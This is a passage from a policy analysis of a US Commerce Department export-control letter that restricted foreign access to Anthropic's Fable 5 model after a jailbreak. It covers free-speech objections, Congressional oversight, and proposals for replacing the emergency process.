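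A related reply is that a model is a working tool. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about a California safety bill, calls the free-speech objection to such laws "quite weak". Courts have upheld limits even on source code when the limits target what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it.

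This reply works well for a request that makes Fable 5 write an attack on a hospital's network. It works less well for the June order, which also stopped everything else the model did. Legion's Canadians, for example, were building software for drafting legal documents. Even under the more lenient test in *Corley*, a restriction may not burden much more speech than its purpose requires.

The order's focus on foreigners complicates the speech claim. The Supreme Court has held that foreign citizens abroad have no First Amendment rights, and the letter allowed Americans in the United States to keep using the models. A plaintiff would have to be a party like Anthropic, claiming a right to speak to foreigners, or Legion, an American company whose work depended on the answers its foreign staff received.

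Vagle's proposal to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system avoids the unsettled question. The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required state film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly if they wanted to ban a film, and prove their case there. Under an is-informed letter, by contrast, the developer has to apply, BIS presumes denial under the section Lutnick cited, and ECRA blocks the ordinary route to court.

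Anthropic could also have made a free-speech argument that does not depend on what a model is. The California case concerned retaliation for chief executive Dario Amodei's public criticism of the Pentagon, which was protected speech, and the judge did not decide whether Claude's answers were speech. The company could have argued that the June order, which Hegseth had celebrated, was also retaliation. But the jailbreak gave Commerce a reason unrelated to Anthropic's opinions, and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling suggests that its judges would have accepted that reason.

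### What Congress has done

Congress wrote ECRA and can change it, but so far its members have mostly asked questions. Commerce did not have to answer the bipartisan House letter about emerging technologies, because individual members cannot force an agency to reply.

Kessler did have to answer questions in person at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. According to S&P Global, he explained that an is-informed letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. A Toronto hospital's license application would therefore have been considered by more departments than the rule that required the license.

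Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat, worried about ad hoc enforcement. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models.

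The budget gives Congress some leverage. BIS asked to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, and Congress could require public reports on is-informed letters in return. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed, would instead expand Commerce's power over hosted models, probably with the same exemption from court review.

### The defense of fast action

Officials have good reasons to want a power they can use within hours. They learned about the jailbreak on a Thursday, when Fable 5 was already on general sale. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as some of them believed, attackers could have exploited it throughout a month-long public comment period. A detailed public explanation could also have shown attackers which technique worked or revealed what intelligence agencies knew.

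Written rules also go out of date, a weakness of the deleted control-list entry with its fixed computation threshold. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, notes that a letter does not prevent Commerce from adopting a more tailored control later. The D.C. Circuit's majority was sympathetic to acting quickly in the Pentagon case, where it accepted "a clean break" instead of a slow inquiry into each use of Claude.

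But the June letter also shows that haste can lead to mistakes. It cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which The Next Web says was evaluating the models at the time. Someone at the State Department would probably have noticed the problem.

Officials have since described the power as more than an emergency measure. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Michael, now vice chair of a White House task force on AI, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Urgency cannot justify that use, because a company can refuse to cooperate without its model being dangerous. Cato adds that no statute limits these powers to the riskiest uses of AI, so a future administration could use them against a company it considered "too woke".

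### Three ways to repair the process

Critics of the order have suggested very different replacements. Some details below depend on how Congress or Commerce would write the rules.

| Approach | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter, as in June | Commerce alone | Whatever it considers enough, with no published findings | Hours | To BIS, or to a court on narrow grounds |
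| Statute for blocking deployment | An agency named by Congress | Technical tests against legal criteria | Before release, or quickly in an emergency | To a court, if Congress allows it |
| Temporary list entry, 0Y521 | Commerce, with Defense and State | Published technical features | Probably weeks | To BIS over a license, or to a court on narrow grounds |
| No model licensing | The developer | Its own tests and any voluntary government tests | As fast as the developer chooses | None before release; lawsuits after harm |

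Anthropic wants a statute. In June it accepted a power to block unsafe releases, and in November Amodei outlined legislation that included outside testing and a power to block risky training. A power over deployment would suit a jailbreak better than export control does, because it would not depend on users' nationality or on the meaning of "export". But it would be a larger power, since it could keep a model from every American. If a model's answers are speech, it would also need protections like those in *Freedman*. Anthropic has an interest in such a statute, because large laboratories can afford mandatory testing more easily than small ones.

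The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, already contains something similar, an emergency shutdown power, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would enforce the act, and CAISI, the government's testing center, would have no role. Mowshowitz, who had not yet studied the full bill, also objects that it would permanently override state laws, so nobody could enforce the rules if the under secretary chose not to. The bill would give the power a clearer legal basis but leave it with the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter, and it would be less certain that decisions would rest on technical evidence.

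Mayer Brown suggests using the temporary category ECCN 0Y521, which needs no new law. Commerce adds an item with the agreement of the Defense and State departments, and the control expires after a year unless BIS extends it. In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images, and required a license for exports to every country except Canada. Legion's developers would have kept their access under those terms.

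A published entry would answer the complaint that Commerce singled out Anthropic. But BIS would have to describe the worrying features publicly, and the government's main test of hacking ability is classified. The dispute over hosted use and ECRA's exemption from the APA would also remain.

The R Street Institute is the most skeptical of licensing. It asks for "durable and predictable" frameworks without naming one, but its arguments weigh against any export license for hosted models. It says export controls work where inspectors can track a physical item by its serial number and visit its location. Hosted models involve no such item abroad, and an American can forward the answers to a foreigner.

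But a hosted model does have a chokepoint in the provider's servers, as Anthropic's shutdown showed. Without licensing, the final decision would also rest with a company that earns money from keeping its model online. Anthropic may well have been right that the June jailbreak was minor, but if a more stubborn company had a model with a worse flaw, the government would need some way to overrule the company.

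An order issued quickly can still be reviewed later. When a federal judge issues an emergency restraining order without hearing the other side, it generally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. Congress could put the same limit on is-informed letters and require Commerce to share its evidence with the developer before any extension. That deadline would have fallen on June 26, the day Commerce sent Anthropic its list of approved institutions.
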